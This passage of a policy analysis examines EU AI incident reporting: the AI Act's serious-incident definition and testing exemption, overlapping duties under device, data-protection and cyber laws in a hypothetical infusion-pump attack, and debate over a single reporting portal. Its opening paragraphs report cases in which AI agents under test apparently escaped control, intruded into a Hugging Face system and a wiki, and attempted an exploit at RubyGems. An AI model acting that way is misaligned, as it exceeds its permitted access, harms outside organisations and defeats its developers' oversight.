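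The definition's requirement of serious harm is a harder problem. Arnold and Llerena say the Hugging Face intrusion caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. It might still count as a fundamental-rights incident if the agents accessed personal data in breach of data protection law, or as serious harm to property, but neither is certain. The Code is much clearer because a cyberattack on another company fits its five-day category. OpenAI has signed the Code, which may be why it reported this incident.

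The same problem weakens the other two cases. On the wiki, the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. At RubyGems, a failed attempt to exploit a flaw would look like a near miss. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. A narrow reading is defensible under the definition as written, even if it keeps regulators from learning about agents that escape control without doing much damage.

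OpenAI has not publicly cited the testing exemption as its reason for not reporting RubyGems. It called the wiki incident a case of misalignment, meaning the models acted in ways their developer did not intend, and said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events. In mid-September it disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's definitions make that reading hard to support, because market placement requires a company to supply the model for distribution or use on the EU market. A company that tests a model on its own servers doesn't supply it to anyone, and the servers may be outside the EU.

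Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the Commission some support. It excludes a developer's own model from the duties when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests other internal uses can fall under the duties. But a recital cannot override the Act's articles, and a safety test seems a poor example of commercial use.

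Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that the exemption should stop applying once an agent leaves the controlled environment and acts in the real world. Article 2(8) says that testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape. Uuk's position makes sense as policy, since the outside company suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it reads the Act more broadly than the wording supports.

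Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption. Lagodinsky told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty" and that lawmakers should update the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad.

A formal investigation might not settle what counts as a serious incident. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would still have to overcome the testing exemption, but it would not have to decide whether the incidents were serious under the Act.

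## Does the split leave regulators with a fragmented picture?

The split leaves regulators with a largely fragmented picture. Authorities in different countries and fields each learn part of what happened, and the Commission may not hear about incidents that companies report only under sectoral law. EU lawmakers are negotiating a law to simplify several kinds of incident reporting, but the Commission's proposal leaves out the AI Act. Including the Act would make filing easier, but regulators would still have to share and compare the reports they receive.

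### One attack, up to eleven reports

Suppose an AI system sets the drug doses in hospital infusion pumps. Attackers exploit a security flaw in the pumps, change the doses and copy patient records. Patients become seriously ill in two large hospitals, one in Belgium and one in Spain. The manufacturer is Belgian. The attack happens in late 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules cover medical devices, and the other laws are the same as today.

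| Who reports | Law | Recipient | Deadline | Is the report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | MDR | Device authorities in Belgium and Spain | 10 days for an unexpected serious deterioration in health; 2 days if the flaw is a serious public health threat | Yes: 2 reports |
| Each hospital | GDPR | Its data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes: 2 reports |
| Each hospital | NIS2 | National cyber incident response team or competent authority | 24 hours for the early warning; 72 hours for the notification; a month after that for the final report | Yes: 2 reports |
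| Manufacturer | AI Act, Article 73 | The authority each state has chosen | 15 days | Only if the leak is a fundamental-rights incident: 0 or 2 reports |
| Each hospital | AI Act, Article 26(5) | Market surveillance authority, normally the device authority | Immediately, which the Commission takes to mean 24 hours | Unclear: 0 or 2 reports |
| Manufacturer | NIS2 | Belgian cyber incident response team or competent authority | Same as for the hospitals | Only if the attack significantly affected its own services: 0 or 1 report |

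Six reports are clearly due, each to a different authority. They require at least ten filings, because NIS2 reports come in three stages. Five more reports may be due, depending on unsettled points of law or on facts that may take weeks to establish.

The leak is the hardest part to classify. A successful attack does not prove that anyone broke data protection law, so the leak may not be a fundamental-rights incident. If poor security did breach the GDPR, the manufacturer would still have to decide whether records from two hospitals amount to the large-scale interference the draft guidance requires. It would also have to decide whether a flaw in the pump's ordinary software is an incident "of an AI system".

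The AI Act exempts the manufacturer from reporting the injuries to the AI Act authority because device law already covers them, but Article 26(5) contains no such exception for deployers such as the hospitals. Read literally, it requires the hospitals to report injuries to that authority even though the manufacturer does not have to, a result lawmakers probably did not intend.

Two other laws should not add to the total. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and CER leaves cybersecurity to NIS2.

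### Do companies file the same facts too often?

DIGITALEUROPE thinks the split does leave regulators with a fragmented picture. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) calls for one portal covering the AI Act and the main cybersecurity laws, and one core template with optional fields for each law. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) also calls for the portal. The association argues that early deadlines take staff away from containing an incident and flood authorities with incomplete reports.

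It wants most laws to adopt a 72-hour deadline, but a footnote excludes Article 73. The exclusion makes sense for its members, because the AI Act allows 10 or 15 days to report most serious incidents, which is longer than 72 hours.

DIGITALEUROPE also wants a common threshold based on NIS2's definition of a "significant incident", which covers severe operational disruption or substantial damage. This would suit the AI Act poorly. For example, a recruitment system that rejects older applicants does not disrupt operations, and the damage to each applicant may be small or hard to prove. DIGITALEUROPE would let each law apply the threshold in its own context, but that would bring back much of the difference between the laws.

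Medical device makers would rather see the AI requirements moved into device law, which could remove their second report altogether.

The best reply to the complaint is that the total number of reports exaggerates the burden on any one organisation. In the pump case, the manufacturer files between two and five of the eleven reports, and each hospital files two or three. The recipients also do different jobs. A device authority can order a recall, a data protection authority can make a hospital warn the patients whose records leaked, and a cyber incident response team can help stop the attack. A report to only one of them would not lead to all three actions.

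Still, much of the content in the two reports is the same. Each hospital has to describe the same attack twice within three days, while treating the injured patients and trying to secure its systems. A shared form would reduce this duplicate work.

### What the single-entry point would do

The Commission proposed a remedy in its Digital Omnibus in November 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build a single-entry point where an organisation files one notification and the relevant parts go to each authority. It would cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER and eIDAS (the EU law on electronic identification and trust services). The Commission also plans to add rules for electricity and aviation.

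Taylor Wessing includes the Cyber Resilience Act because ENISA would extend the reporting platform it is already building under that law. But DIGITALEUROPE treats the Act as missing and wants the regulation to state that the two platforms will be one.

The proposal would mainly change where organisations report. It would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit GDPR reports to breaches that pose a high risk to people. NIS2's 24-hour warning and DORA's four-hour deadline would stay. Taylor Wessing points out that organisations would still have to work out which laws apply to an incident and whether it meets each law's threshold.

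In the pump case, each hospital could meet its GDPR and NIS2 duties through one portal, but it would still have to follow two timetables. The manufacturer would gain very little, because the portal covers neither device law nor the AI Act.

The Commission does not seem to have explained publicly why it left out AI Act reports.

The European Commission's summary of the digital package describes the portal as a way to streamline reporting of "cyber incidents", which suggests that the Commission saw it mainly as a cybersecurity tool. Many AI Act reports would fit that purpose only partly, because they would not involve a security breach. But the portal does cover CER reports, which can concern floods or sabotage.

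Timing is another possible reason, but a weak one. No provider has to report on a high-risk system before December 2027, and the portal would not be ready until after that. ENISA would have 18 months to build it once the regulation enters into force, which means the second half of 2028 even if the law is adopted in early 2027.

Luxembourg's regulator ILR asked for the AI Act to be added to the portal, in comments that the Council of the EU collected in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In slides for member states, which the Council circulated under the same title, the Commission estimated that the portal would cost €6 million to develop and that each law added later would cost €500,000.

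### Why six governments oppose a central portal

The Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden rejected a single entry point in a joint paper that the Council of the EU circulated as *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argue that reporting is part of getting help, because a company under attack contacts a national team it knows and trusts, and that team supports it through the crisis. They also object that most organisations operate in only one or a few member states, and that a portal holding details of weaknesses across 27 countries would be a serious security risk.

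The six governments instead propose a website, run by ENISA, that tells organisations where, when and how to report and links to the national forms. It would collect no incident data. They want the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions first.

CENTR (2026), the association of European national domain registries such as those for .nl and .be, shares many of these concerns. It warns that a central portal would be a single point of failure, vulnerable to simple configuration errors as well as attacks. It prefers national portals but, unlike the six governments, does not consider information websites sufficient.

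The Commission had already answered some of this in its February slides. It described the portal as a "conduit" that would preserve direct contact with national authorities, and said existing national platforms could connect to it. ENISA could design the portal without central data storage, which would reduce the security risk. An outage could still block reports unless organisations had another way to file them.

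Staffing is a further concern. The Commission expects eight ENISA staff to maintain the portal. In *Regulatory Simplification*, written for the telecoms company Telefónica, Talayero San Miguel considers this too few for a round-the-clock service in 24 languages.

One objection to a common reporting portal is much weaker for AI than for cybersecurity. CENTR argues that most EU companies report in only one country because NIS2, DORA and the GDPR generally assign supervision to the country where a company is established. Article 73 reports go to authorities in the country where the incident occurred, so a small Dutch firm whose recruitment system discriminates in eight countries may have to report in all eight. The firm would benefit from a common portal far more than a Dutch hospital reporting a cybersecurity incident would.

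Member states have sided with the critics for now. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would replace the EU portal with a national entry point in each state and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It also includes provisions on harmonising notifications and handling those that cross borders.

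Building national platforms could cost more than the Commission's plan. The Commission estimated that a national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million. If all 27 states built one, the total would be roughly €4 million to €40 million, although some already have suitable systems.

The title of the Council of the EU's negotiating mandate lists the AI Act among the affected laws, while the Commission's original title did not. The Council's text would apparently amend the Act, but that alone does not mean that AI incident reports would go through the national entry points.

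White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council and Parliament can begin negotiating once Parliament has its own position. Parliament appears not to have voted by early December. CENTR reported in July that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU portal, so the national version may not survive.

### Who would notice a pattern?

In the pump case, the Spanish device authority knows about the injuries, the data protection authority knows about the stolen records, and the cyber team knows how the attackers got in. Information about the other hospital is split the same way among their Belgian counterparts.

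The laws provide for some information sharing. Under NIS2, national teams inform other affected countries and ENISA about cross-border incidents, and under the MDR, device authorities can appoint one authority to coordinate an assessment. But most of these arrangements connect authorities that apply the same law, so the Spanish device authority may find it easier to learn about the injuries in Belgium than about the data theft in Spain.

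The main safeguard against a fragmented picture is national authorities' duty to notify the Commission of serious incidents. It is uncertain whether this duty covers incidents that companies report only under sectoral law, but its reference to "any serious incident" suggests that it does. Serious injuries to patients meet the definition in Article 3(49) even when the manufacturer reports them only under the Medical Devices Regulation, because Article 73(10) limits what the manufacturer must report under the AI Act without changing the definition.

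However, the duty falls on authorities with a role under the AI Act. A device authority usually has such a role and would have to pass on the injury reports, but a cyber incident response team often does not. Authorities could also argue that they need to forward only what they receive under Article 73. Under either reading, an authority can notify the Commission of an AI incident only if the sectoral report shows that AI was involved.

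Splitting reports between authorities can hide a problem when products in different fields share a component. Suppose a hospital triage tool, a credit-scoring system and a recruitment system all run on one general-purpose model, and the model underrates people who write imperfect Spanish. Three regulators could each treat this as a problem with one product. The AI Office might make the connection, but only if it receives the reports and they identify the model. The split matters less for patterns within one field, and the defence of the present system is that many dangerous patterns are of this kind. For example, a device authority that receives several reports about one pump does not need to know about faulty credit scores.

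### Will authorities apply the same threshold?

National regulators may classify the same incident differently, because the draft guidance sets no numerical threshold for "large scale", its test for fundamental-rights incidents. For example, Belgium could decide that the theft of 2,000 patient records meets the test, while Spain could decide that it doesn't.

All national authorities apply the same regulation, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, can issue recommendations on incident reports. This should reduce fragmentation, but a similar arrangement under the GDPR has not fully standardised data breach reporting. The GDPR has applied directly in member states since 2018 and also has a board of national authorities, yet Taylor Wessing still describes a patchwork of national forms for reporting breaches. The Digital Omnibus proposal would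 have that board draw up a common template and a common list of high-risk breaches.

Capacity is a more immediate problem. Member states had to designate their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and their delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Luxembourg is further along. By March 2026 it listed ILR, its NIS2 regulator for most sectors outside finance, as an AI market surveillance authority. If AI contributed to a power failure there, the cybersecurity report and the AI Act report could reach the same regulator. ILR's SERIMA platform can also take reports under several laws for several regulators.

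Civil-society groups have worried more about weak enforcement than about duplicate forms. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a response to the Commission's call for evidence on simplification, urged the Commission to enforce the existing Article 73 requirements and reject calls to "stop the clock" on the Act. The later delay gives authorities more time to hire and train staff, but it also prolongs the period without mandatory reports.

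### A common portal or a common regulator?

The single-entry point would give companies a common portal for filing reports without creating a common regulator to assess them and decide what to do. Article 75(1a) makes the AI Office the common regulator for some AI systems, but it does not create a portal for reporting under other laws.

The main arguments for sectoral regulators are their expertise and their power to act. In the pump case, someone has to decide quickly whether hospitals should disconnect the pumps, even though disconnecting them could also endanger patients. A device authority has the medical knowledge and legal powers to make that decision, and manufacturers already know how to contact it. A general AI regulator would probably have to consult the device authority anyway.

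A central regulator could more easily compare incidents across fields and apply one threshold. This ability would matter most for harms such as discrimination, where individual cases look minor but the same model may have caused many of them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer evidence that a central reporting system can work alongside separate ones. They examined incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. One of their examples is collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7%.

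Several channels therefore produced a fuller record than one would have, but the regulator was able to combine their information. The EU also has many channels but lacks a reliable way to do this. Wei and Heim mention one option, a "federated" arrangement in which organisations keep their own systems but use a common reporting standard.

The comparison has limits. Wei and Heim draw lessons for the United States. They also exclude security incidents, so their work applies better to the biased language model than to the attack on the pumps. Bird strikes are also easier to recognise than discrimination by software.

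They also found that few systems serve both learning and accountability well, because people report less freely to a body that can punish them. Moving every report to a central regulator would not solve that problem. If the regulator could impose fines, companies would have the same reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

A common reporting standard looks more achievable than a common regulator, and it would address more of the problem than a portal alone. If every report named the AI system, the underlying model and its version, authorities could search for related cases while keeping their own powers. They would also need a right to see one another's reports, or at least a shared index of them. A portal without central storage, the design that best answers the six governments' security concerns, would provide neither, so the Spanish device authority would still not know about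 the stolen records unless someone told it.
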